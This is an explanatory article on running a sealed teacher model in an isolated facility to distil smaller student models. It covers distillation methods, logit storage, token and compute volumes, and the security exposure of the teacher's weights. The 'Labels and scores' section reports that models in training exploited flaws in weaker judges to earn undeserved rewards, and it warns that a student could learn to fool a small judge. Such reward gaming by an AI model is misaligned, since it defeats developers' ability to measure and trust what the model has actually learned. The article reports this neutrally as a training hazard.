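# Running a sealed teacher model to train smaller models, and what this exposes of its weights

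## What is a sealed teacher model, and why must it still run?

A sealed teacher model is a large AI model that its developer keeps in an isolated facility and uses to train smaller models. Customers have access only to the smaller models. This arrangement is attractive for security because the most capable model never sits on a public-facing server, and it also saves money because a small model costs less to run than a large one. But the teacher has to run to train the smaller models, and a running model is easier to steal than a stored one, though how much easier depends on how much the training requires it to run.

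### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out for protection because they condense everything that went into training, including the computing power, data and algorithmic tricks. A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. RAND lists computing power, which it estimates costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights.

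A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. Inference means running a trained model. A model can read existing text quickly because it can process all the tokens at once. It writes more slowly, one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. In both cases, it computes a score at every position for each token that could come next. A simple formula converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

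Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so they have both a total and an active parameter count. Meta reports in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that its Llama 4 Maverick model has 400 billion parameters (here, the weights), of which 17 billion are active for any one token. The active count determines roughly how much arithmetic each token requires, but the model's memory use depends on the total count, because all the weights must be available even when most of them are not being used.

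### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation, which a company does with its own models or under a licence, from adversarial distillation, in which outsiders collect a model's answers to build a rival. The Forum lists making smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship model as a standard authorised use, and a sealed teacher is used for this purpose.

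The student can learn from text the teacher wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher scores every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on current training recipes, has examples of all three in recent models.

### Why the teacher can't stay in a vault

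A company with millions of users can save a lot of computation on every answer by serving a student instead of its teacher. Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's unreleased teacher for the Llama 4 models, has 288 billion active parameters and its student Maverick has 17 billion, so Behemoth needs roughly 17 times as much arithmetic per token.

The developer cannot just store the big model as a file, because the model must run to write or score text. Encrypting the weights, locking the disks in a safe and splitting the key between several people would make the weights hard to steal, but the developer could not use the model while it was locked away. When the model runs, chips load the weights into memory and compute with them, and the weights must be unencrypted during the computation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that this makes the chips' computing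 cores attractive targets for physical attack.

A developer training a single student on a fixed body of text can run the teacher once, save its outputs, and never run it again. But the developer must run the teacher again to train a student with new skills, or to add training data that the teacher hasn't labelled. Meta, for example, reused computation from Behemoth's own training for most of the student's data, but had to run Behemoth again on the additional material. On-policy distillation needs the teacher to run during the student's training, because the teacher scores text that the student writes as it trains.

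So the teacher has to run again for every round of teaching, but it doesn't serve customers. RAND assumed that frontier models have to be online almost constantly for customers, and treated this as a constraint on how far a developer can isolate them. A sealed teacher serves only the developer's own training runs, which can tolerate a slow connection, a queue or a weekend's shutdown better than paying customers can.

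### The attacker and the building

How much isolation a model needs depends on who might try to break in. Most of this discussion uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and sets out five security levels. The categories mark thresholds along a continuum, so their boundaries are rough. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) explained that a developer at Level 1 can fend off amateurs, Level 3 concerns cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5, or SL5, is for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target. She estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing Level 2 and working towards Level 3.

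Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its March 2026 draft standard describes the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can work for years and spend up to $1 billion, and they start with state infrastructure and with access that their institutions have built up over decades. They may recruit or plant insiders, tamper with hardware before it arrives, break in physically or over a network, pick up signals that equipment leaks, or feed the model harmful inputs. A defender therefore can't rely on any single barrier to stop them.

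Thiergart and colleagues propose a layout with an outer and an inner part. The outer part is the SL5 Network, where the developer builds and uses its protected models. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network, though it may span several buildings joined by encrypted links. The inner part consists of weight enclaves, where all work that touches the weights directly takes place: training, fine-tuning, inference, and research on the model's internal workings. Each enclave occupies a single physical facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run inside, so a researcher can't open a session there and try things out. A hardware cap on outgoing data, called the egress limit, is meant to make copying out the whole model impractically slow even if the other defences fail. Entering without an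 escort requires the highest of five clearance grades, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. The draft standard allows inference inside the enclaves, but this design has not yet been demonstrated. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that commercial AI chips do not yet meet the design's requirements, and they aim for SL5 to be available to laboratories by 2028 or 2029.

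The draft is mainly meant for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where the model's most valuable work stays in the building. This case also differs somewhat from a sealed teacher. Lower-risk models may run outside the enclaves, and a distilled student might qualify. But the public cannot reach anything in the SL5 Network, so a student that serves the public has to run elsewhere, and either the teacher's outputs or the finished student must cross the air gap. The draft counts the outputs of protected models among the assets to defend, because an adversary could distil from them, but a developer with a sealed teacher deliberately sends out such outputs or a model made from them.

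If the teacher is to label text from the internet, that text must also enter the facility. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate staging area until it has passed screening for hidden attacks, but they concede that the best screening now available is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries.

### Do developers already hold back a teacher?

The best documented case is Behemoth, which by Meta's account had nearly 2 trillion parameters. In April 2025 Meta announced the release of two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and credited their quality to distillation from Behemoth, which was still in training and which Meta did not release. Meta then delayed Behemoth's release more than once, and TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* connects the delays with doubts about whether large models were still improving. Nothing in this suggests that Meta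 held Behemoth back to protect it from spies, but the case does establish that a company can release student models while it keeps their teacher private and continues to run it.

The evidence about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is less clear. In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and chosen not to release it. They wrote that the company instead used Opus to generate training data and to help score answers while training an improved version of its mid-sized model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They said Anthropic did this because of cost, as Sonnet got much better while remaining about as cheap to run. They named no source alongside the claim.

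In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the Opus story, which is the natural reading. But Anthropic sold two versions under the same name, and Patel and colleagues were writing about the later one, the "new" 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained nine to twelve months before his essay, which means the first months of 2024, and released 15 months after GPT-4, which means June 2024. Both dates fit the original version. His denial may well cover the later version too, but the two accounts could also both be true, so the Opus story is best treated as an unconfirmed report.

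In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model Mythos from the public and gave a small group of organisations access for cybersecurity testing, as Scientific American reported in *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Anthropic cited the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing capacity probably also played a part. If so, the decision involved both reasons for having a sealed teacher, danger and serving cost. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic used Mythos as a teacher, and the restriction alone doesn't settle the question, because a developer can restrict a model without training anything from it.

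Many of the teachers in this year's training recipes are no bigger than their students, according to Hugging Face's survey. A laboratory trains several copies of one model, each on a speciality such as mathematics or coding, and then distils them all into a single model. Laboratories also still use large teachers to train small students, as with Google's Gemma 3 and the Qwen3 models, and the sealed teacher extends this older pattern.

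### An example to calculate with

None of these developers has published its teacher's full workload, so the figures below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The example teacher has about as many total parameters as Behemoth, but fewer active ones.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Example teacher | 2 trillion parameters, 200 billion active per token; 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter |
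| Example student | 200 billion parameters, 20 billion active per token; 400 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter |
| Small job | The teacher writes 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, 4 billion tokens in all |
| Text job | The teacher writes 1 trillion tokens of training text |
| Labelling job | The teacher reads 15 trillion tokens and records its 256 likeliest next tokens, with their probabilities, at each position |

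The student needs about a tenth of the teacher's arithmetic per token, so using it to serve customers saves computation. The text job is 250 times the size of the small job. In the labelling job, the teacher writes no prose but produces nearly 4 quadrillion token-probability pairs.

### Exposure

Each job's exposure is the added chance of losing the weights because the teacher is in use, compared with keeping the same teacher encrypted in its safe. Teaching changes four things.

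A big job may need more than one running copy of the model because one set of machines may be too slow, and each further copy puts another 2 terabytes of usable weights on another group of machines. The people and code with access add to the exposure, from the technician who replaces a failed part to each signed program that handles the weights. Outgoing data matters because a thief can try to hide stolen weights in traffic that the developer expects to see. Time in use matters especially against this attacker, who has years to try and may need only one week when security lapses.

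The four conflict with each other. A developer who doubles the number of running copies can finish a job in about half the time, but has to guard twice as many machines during the job. The same amount of output also leaves the enclave twice as fast, so a tight egress limit could cancel the time saved and make the extra copies sit idle.

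## What does a student need from its teacher?

A teacher can do four things for a student: write text for it to copy, judge answers, give next-token probabilities for existing text, and score text the student has just written. For a sealed teacher, these tasks differ mainly in whether the teacher can finish before the student's training starts or has to keep running until training ends.

### Written text

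The teacher reads a prompt, such as a maths problem, and generates a solution one token at a time. The developer throws out the bad solutions and trains the student to predict the good ones. The student receives only text, so the teacher can generate all the solutions before training starts.

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts. For written text, developers use the cross-entropy loss:

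$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token the teacher wrote at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything it wrote before that, and $q$ is the student's probability for the token. The loss is zero if the student gives every token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for ordinary training on existing text, so a developer can distil from the teacher's written text with the training software it already has.

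Text also requires the least access to the teacher. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers in its experiments. Each teacher writes a brief solution and then expands it. The method uses only this text, so it needs no weights, logits or hidden reasoning.

According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, write four solutions to each science problem and 16 to the harder ones. For mathematics, NVIDIA started with 95,164 problems and kept 545,431 solutions that a second model had judged correct. A developer can also use its own models to write the responses. The Chinese company Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on millions of examples whose responses came from specialised in-house checkpoints (saved versions of a model), according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

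### Labels and scores

A teacher that judges answers reads more text than it generates. It reads a question and one or two answers, then generates a verdict, which is a quality rating, a mark of right or wrong, or a preference between two answers. The verdict may be a single number, but a judge that reasons first also generates that reasoning. Developers use verdicts to filter training examples and as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training makes the better attempts more likely.

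If the answers already exist, the teacher can judge them in advance. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers during training, so the judge has to run at the same time. A developer could train a smaller judge on the teacher's stored verdicts and use it during training in place of the teacher.

A smaller judge can be good enough when it has a reference answer. NVIDIA used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to compare the maths solutions with reference answers, which is easier than solving the problems. Without a reference answer, a weak judge can do harm. As NVIDIA's models became more capable, they more often exploited flaws in the judge to earn undeserved rewards, particularly when the judge was smaller or less capable. NVIDIA responded by building a judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself, which scores two answers separately and then ranks them. Using a small judge in place of the sealed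 teacher would therefore keep the teacher offline, but the student might learn to fool the judge instead of answering well.

Some developers don't use a separate judge. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also judges its own attempts against written rubrics, and DeepSeek reports that this required only a small set of human annotations.

### Probabilities on existing text

A teacher can also label text without generating any. It reads a document in one pass and gives its next-token probabilities at every position. The document itself contains only the token that did come next, whereas the teacher's probabilities also cover the alternatives. The student learns to match them by lowering the forward KL loss, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler:

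$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the model's full list of tokens, with $p(v)$ as the teacher's probability and $q(v)$ as the student's. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) uses a different formula, $-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$. It differs from the forward KL only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so both change the student's weights in the same direction.

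A developer can mix this loss with the ordinary one, so that the student learns from both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next token. Busbridge and colleagues found that training on the teacher's probabilities alone gave results statistically similar to those of the best mixture.

The teacher can do this work in advance, as in the labelling job. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that storing the probabilities removes the teacher from the training loop.

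### Scoring what the student writes

A student trained only on its teacher's text learns to continue good text. When it makes a mistake in its own writing, it has to continue from a kind of text its training never covered, a problem researchers call exposure bias. On-policy distillation is meant to avoid this by training the student on its own writing.

The teacher generates nothing here either. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one forward pass, meaning one run of the text through the network, that gives a signal for every token the student wrote. The usual loss is the reverse KL:

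$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The teacher and student have swapped places in the formula, so each token is now weighted by the student's probability. Because the student sampled its token from $q$, the developer can estimate the whole sum from that one token. Training uses $\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$ as the token's reward, which is positive if the token is more probable under the teacher than under the student. *GLM-5* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* all give versions of this formula.

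The teacher has to be live for this training, but its scores can arrive slightly late. NVIDIA runs the student's writing, the teacher's scoring and the weight updates as a pipeline, so the student has changed a little by the time the scores for its text come back. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA corrects for a lag of one training step and ignores any token whose probability has changed more than fivefold in either direction. This is evidence that the training tolerates a short delay, but it doesn't show that the training would work if a developer carried the text in and the scores out once a week.

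Developers can choose the direction of the KL divergence independently of whether the teacher or the student writes the text. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a small engineering model, applies the forward KL to text that the student wrote, which still requires the teacher to be running during training.

### The three losses on one example

Suppose the text so far is "To get to work I take the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives "bus" and "train" most of the probability and "piano" almost none. One student is too narrow and has nearly ruled out "train". Another is too loose and gives "piano" a quarter of its probability. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

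| | bus | train | piano | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Loose student | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

A student trained on written text sees only the one token that the teacher picked at each position. If the teacher wrote "bus", the cross-entropy loss is $-\log 0.96 = 0.04$ for the narrow student and $-\log 0.45 = 0.80$ for the loose one, so the narrow student looks nearly perfect. If the teacher wrote "train", the losses are 3.91 and 1.20, and the narrow student looks much worse than the loose one. Over many samples, the losses average 1.59 and 0.96. Subtracting 0.75, the part that depends only on the teacher, leaves the forward KL values in the table. Training on text and training on probabilities therefore have the same target, but the probabilities give the student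 information at one position that it would otherwise need many samples to estimate.

The two KL losses rank the students differently. The forward KL penalises the narrow student heavily for missing "train", which the teacher would write 38% of the time. The reverse KL penalises the loose student slightly more, because it would write "piano" one time in four. The loose student's fault may matter more in a model that has to write long answers by itself, because one absurd token can spoil everything after it.

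The example also shows that the one-token shortcut is noisy. When the loose student writes "piano", its reward is $\log(0.02/0.25) = -2.53$. The reward is 0.29 for "bus" and 0.24 for "train". The average is −0.43, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed, but a single sample can be far from that average. DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary at each position instead, citing this noise and the unstable training it often causes.

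### Why developers keep only a few probabilities

A real vocabulary is much larger. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 models use one with 262,000 entries, so a complete set of probabilities would hold 262,000 numbers for every token of training text. A handful of these numbers usually account for nearly all of the probability, so a developer can save a great deal of storage by dropping the rest.

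Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that for the smaller models in that family, from the Flash size down, it approximated the teacher's probabilities with a "k-sparse distribution", which keeps values for only $k$ tokens at each position. Google says it did this to reduce storage. Even the sparse version multiplies storage and data traffic by $k$, but Google judged this worthwhile because the smaller models improved so much. It doesn't give the value of $k$.

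The Gemma 3 report gives the number of logits used as 256 per token, about a thousandth of the vocabulary. Google draws these 256 at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the chosen ones to add up to 1. The labelling job takes its number from Gemma 3 but uses a simpler method, recording the 256 most likely tokens. The newer *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes its pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, as similar to Gemma 3's. Its pre-training section doesn't give a number of logits, so it is unclear whether Google still uses 256.

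Dropping probabilities distorts what the student learns. Keeping only the top two tokens in the bus example and rescaling them gives "bus" 0.61, "train" 0.39 and "piano" zero. That error is small, but a real vocabulary has thousands of unlikely tokens, and the student would learn that all of them are impossible. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* cites two earlier projects in which keeping too few of the top tokens made the student worse than training on the full distribution did. A random draw like Google's occasionally includes unlikely tokens. *Micius-Flash* instead keeps the top 32 probabilities and adds up the rest into one "other" category, so the student learns how much probability lies outside the 32 but not how it is divided among the remaining tokens.

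In on-policy distillation, developers differ widely in how much the teacher returns for each token:

- *Motif 3* (2026) uses a single number, the teacher's log-probability for the token the student wrote.
- *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for reading documents, compares that method with matching several candidate tokens at each position, and reports better overall results from the second.
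- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the full vocabulary, as DeepSeek does.

DeepSeek found it prohibitive to store full logits for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, even on disk, so it saves its teachers' hidden states instead. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model holds just before it produces its logits, and it is much shorter than the vocabulary. A final block of weights, the output head, turns the hidden state into logits. DeepSeek keeps a copy of each teacher's output head on the training machines, which rebuild the full logits when they need them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same method. In *Building Telecom Language Models with RSOD* (2026), a smaller project, the hidden states took 68 gigabytes where full logits would have taken 1.5 terabytes, even though the larger figure covers only the positions the student generated.

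This saves a lot of data, but whoever trains the student needs a copy of the output head, which is part of the teacher's weights. If the student trained outside the enclave, the developer would have to send out a piece of the model it is trying to protect. Assuming the example teacher has hidden states of 16,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 260,000 tokens, its output head would hold about 4 billion weights, or only 0.2% of the total. The telecom project avoids this problem because its teacher and student share one frozen output head, but a student a tenth of its teacher's size would normally have its own.

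### Teachers the size of their students

The on-policy distillation recipes of 2026 mostly combine specialist models rather than shrink a large one. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach one model mathematics, coding, web search and other skills in stages, the skills from one stage tend to fade during the next. Many laboratories therefore train a set of specialists and merge them into one model, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

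For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Distilling from these specialists entirely replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning in its previous recipe. NVIDIA used two rounds of distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra and started some of the second round's teachers from the first round's student. Solar Open 2's developers sent each prompt to only one of twelve specialists, so the teachers' total computation depended on the amount of text, not on the number of teachers.

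The GLM-5 team used the final checkpoints of earlier training stages as teachers, instead of specialists, to restore skills that GLM-5 had since lost. A student can also be its own teacher. In October 2026 NVIDIA reported that four specialists supplied 90% of the teaching for Nemotron 3.5 Super and a "self-anchor" supplied the other 10%. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains the idea for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose pool of teachers can include a frozen copy of the student. The copy keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar behavior.

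Xiaomi published the clearest results, for MiMo-V2-Flash. Its report compares the student's scores before and after distillation with those of the best available teacher on each of 12 benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the student rose from 89.3 to 94.1, while its teacher scored 93.9. After distillation the student beat the best teacher on eight benchmarks, mostly by less than a point, but did much worse on BrowseComp, a test of web research, with 45.4 against 51.7. On five benchmarks the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, and on one of those, creative writing, distillation lowered its score from 90.1 to 86.2. The method combines existing skills well, if unevenly, and these results give little reason to expect a student to far surpass its teachers.

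This mostly helps a developer with a sealed teacher. Merging specialists is a large part of current post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a finished product, and the developer can do it outside the enclave with models no more sensitive than the student. The sealed teacher has to run only for what the smaller models can't provide.

### When a larger teacher has to score live

Some developers still use a larger teacher live. The OvisOCR3 developers distilled 4-billion-parameter teachers into a 0.8-billion-parameter student. Qwen3's small models also learned on-policy from a big teacher. According to Hugging Face, the Qwen3 report found that this took about a tenth of the GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) that reinforcement learning did, and gave better results. The saving is plausible because reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole answer, while a teacher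 gives feedback on every token. The GLM-5 team adds that on-policy distillation doesn't need a group of answers to each prompt for comparison, as reinforcement learning does.

A larger teacher may not always be better. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that improving the teacher helps a student up to a point, then makes it worse. They call this the capacity gap, and attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can learn rather than to size alone. The Gemma 3 team also says that studies commonly find small models learn better from smaller teachers. But the team suspects that many of these studies used settings in which a worse teacher helped by preventing overfitting, and it used a large teacher for Gemma 3's own post-training. Busbridge and colleagues trained on at most 512 billion tokens, far fewer than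 the 14 trillion Google used for its largest Gemma 3 model, so their results don't settle what a sealed teacher of 2 trillion parameters could do for a student a tenth of its size.

If a developer wants its sealed teacher to score live, the two training efforts have to run together. At every step, the student's new text has to go to the teacher, and the student can't get far ahead until the scores come back. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, one step meant 1,024 answers of up to 192,000 tokens each. An outage on either side soon stops the other. This traffic has to cross the enclave's boundary unless the student is trained inside it too. The parts can be closely integrated. DeepSeek's system, for example, keeps the weights of all the teachers in central storage and loads them whenever there is text to score.

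NVIDIA's experience also suggests that live scoring may not work on its own when the teacher's training was very different from the student's. Such teachers gave poor results at first. NVIDIA thinks their scores were less reliable because the student's text was unlike the text these teachers were trained on. It solved the problem by first training the student briefly on data from the teacher's own training. A student might well need the same warm-up before learning from a sealed teacher many times its size, and the teacher would then have to write or share some text before it could score any.

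A developer may be able to get much of the benefit without the live link. The sealed teacher could write solutions in advance, the developer could train student-sized specialists on them outside the enclave, and those specialists could do the live scoring. NVIDIA trained a similar specialist, its general reasoning teacher, which started as a copy of the student and learned from text written mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student had trailed DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all six benchmarks NVIDIA lists, with the largest gap, 68.9 to 85.5, on a set of hard mathematics problems called Apex Shortlist. After training, the specialist was within a point of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four of the benchmarks, ahead by more than that on one and behind by more on the other. Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning after the training on text, and NVIDIA doesn't report the two effects separately. The example student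 is also much smaller relative to its teacher than NVIDIA's student was to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it might lose more at each step.

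## How many tokens and how much computation does teaching take?

Published teaching jobs range from a few billion tokens to more than 10 trillion. A token takes about the same arithmetic whether the teacher reads it or writes it, so a token count is enough for a rough estimate of the computation. Writing is slower, though, so a developer planning a job also needs to know how many tokens the teacher has to write.

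### Published volumes

The smallest jobs produce reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that include the teacher's intermediate steps. In an early case, DeepSeek used its January 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to prepare roughly 800,000 samples. It then trained small Qwen and Llama models on them, by what Hugging Face calls plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The small job uses the same number of samples and assumes 5,000 tokens per solution. Current solutions may well be longer, since NVIDIA discarded every reasoning response under 5,000 tokens for Nemotron 3.5 Super, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Some trace jobs are also much bigger. In a guide to synthetic data, Hugging Face reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai generated 500 billion reasoning tokens for GLM-4.5, 125 times as many as in the small job.

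Developers also have models write text for pre-training, mostly by rephrasing web pages as lessons, tables or questions and answers. One of the largest documented examples is the text generated for Trinity Large, an open model from the American company Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a training mix of 20 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were multilingual and 800 billion were code. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* gives a higher total for the Trinity models, more than 10 trillion.

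These volumes don't always reflect what one model needs. NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens by translating English documents into 22 Indian languages, but it set aside only 10 billion tokens of Nemotron 3.5 Super's training for Indian-language text, some of it natural rather than translated. It plans to release the whole collection for other developers to use. Some totals also mix generated text with collected text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 2.5 trillion new English tokens, which include ordinary web pages as well as pages that a model rephrased or translated.

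A teacher that supplies probabilities processes existing text and doesn't have to generate any. For Nemotron 3.5 Super and its smaller sibling Lightning, NVIDIA recorded the 128 most likely tokens at each position from the next larger Nemotron 3 model, over a trillion tokens for each student. Other developers have trained students on closer to the 15 trillion tokens of the labelling job. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes students that trained on 10 to 12 trillion tokens with the top 32 scores from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Google's largest Gemma 3 model trained on 14 trillion. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives figures for the older Gemma 2 family of 2 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 8 trillion for the middle one.

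The table lists these figures, newest first within each kind of work. It also includes FinePhrase, an open dataset of rephrased web pages from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), and two older cases mentioned in that paper.

| Model or dataset | What the teacher did | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Wrote reasoning | 500 billion tokens | Hugging Face |
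| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Wrote reasoning and other answers | About 800,000 samples | DeepSeek |
| NVIDIA's Indian-language text (October 2026) | Wrote translations | 2.83 trillion tokens | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| FinePhrase (April 2026) | Rephrased web pages | 486 billion tokens | Niklaus and colleagues |
| Trinity Large (February 2026) | Rephrased web pages and code | Over 8 trillion tokens | Sirovatka and colleagues |
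| NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC (2024) | Rephrased web pages | About 2 trillion tokens | Niklaus and colleagues |
| Microsoft's phi-4 (2024) | Wrote pre-training text | Hundreds of billions of tokens | Niklaus and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning (October 2026) | Only read | 1 trillion tokens each | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| LFM2 (2025) | Only read | 10 to 12 trillion tokens | *LFM2 Technical Report* |
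| Gemma 3, largest model (2025) | Only read | 14 trillion tokens | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |

Gemma 4 is missing because Google has not published a figure. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the training data only in general terms, and Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, notes that neither version of the report gives a token count for any of the five model sizes. The companies most likely to own a model worth sealing disclose the least. OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how much training text their own models write or label, and Google doesn't say for Gemini. Meta hasn't said how many tokens Behemoth labelled after its own training.

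### Does the best model have to write all this?

The evidence on rephrasing suggests that multi-trillion-token jobs don't need the strongest available model, which makes them less alarming for a sealed teacher. Niklaus and colleagues had Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, rewrite the same kind of web pages as maths problems. They trained a separate 1.2-billion-parameter student on each set, mixed half and half with ordinary web text, and averaged its scores over 12 benchmarks. The student scored 15.31 with text from the 1-billion generator and 14.76 with text from the 27-billion one. With a 6.2-billion-parameter student, the scores were 16.85 and 16.69. Repeat runs with different random seeds varied by up to about half a point, so the choice of generator made little difference once it had at least a billion parameters.

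*BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI's study of the same question, also found that the quality of the rephrasing model didn't predict the quality of the data. However, an earlier project, REWIRE, concluded that rephrasing needs large models. When Niklaus and colleagues tried REWIRE's more complicated prompt, a 4-billion-parameter generator beat a 1-billion-parameter one by 14.58 to 13.72.

All of these students are much smaller than the example student. A rephrasing model only has to restate facts that are already on the page, whereas a hard maths problem requires the teacher to find the answer. So a developer could probably leave bulk rephrasing to an ordinary model outside the enclave and save the sealed teacher for text that a weaker model would get wrong. The text job's trillion tokens would then be a high estimate of what the sealed teacher has to write.

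### Operations per token

To process one token, a model performs about 2 operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training on that token takes about 6 operations per parameter, 2 for the same forward pass and 4 for working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. Busbridge and colleagues give both of these usual rules of thumb, but they use a more exact formula for their own experiments because the rules underestimate the computation small models need to read long texts.

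Suppose a teacher with $N_T$ active parameters labels $D$ tokens, and a student with $N_S$ active parameters trains on them once. The teacher's share of the work, relative to the student's, is

$$\frac{2 N_T D}{6 N_S D} = \frac{N_T}{3 N_S}$$

The number of tokens cancels out, so labelling takes more computation than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters. For the example models, the ratio of labelling to training computation is 200/60, or about 3.3. It would be 5.6 if Behemoth labelled every token for Maverick. NVIDIA chose teachers closer to its students in size. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the teacher of that name has 55 billion active parameters and its student, Nemotron 3.5 Super, has 12 billion, so the ratio is 1.5.

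The number of probabilities the teacher records barely affects the computation, because one forward pass scores the whole vocabulary anyway. But recording too few can make the teacher worse than useless. In *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), small students that learned from fewer than 25 of the most likely tokens did worse than students with no teacher, and students needed about 300 to come close to those that learned from the full distribution. NVIDIA can use only 128 partly because it adds an "other" entry, as in *Micius-Flash*.

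### The three jobs in operations

The table applies the two rules to the example figures, on the assumption that the developer trained the teacher on 30 trillion tokens and trains the student on 15 trillion.

| Work | Calculation | Operations | Compared with training the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 2 × 200 billion × 4 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.004% |
| Text job | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion | 4 × 10²³ | 1.1% |
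| Labelling job | 2 × 200 billion × 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
| Training the student | 6 × 20 billion × 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

Even if the teacher had to write four solutions for each one the developer keeps, the small job would need only about 1/5,600 of the computation that went into training the teacher. The labelling job is 3,750 times the size of the small job without the discarded solutions. It would take the computers that trained the teacher about a sixth of the original training time if they worked at the same efficiency.

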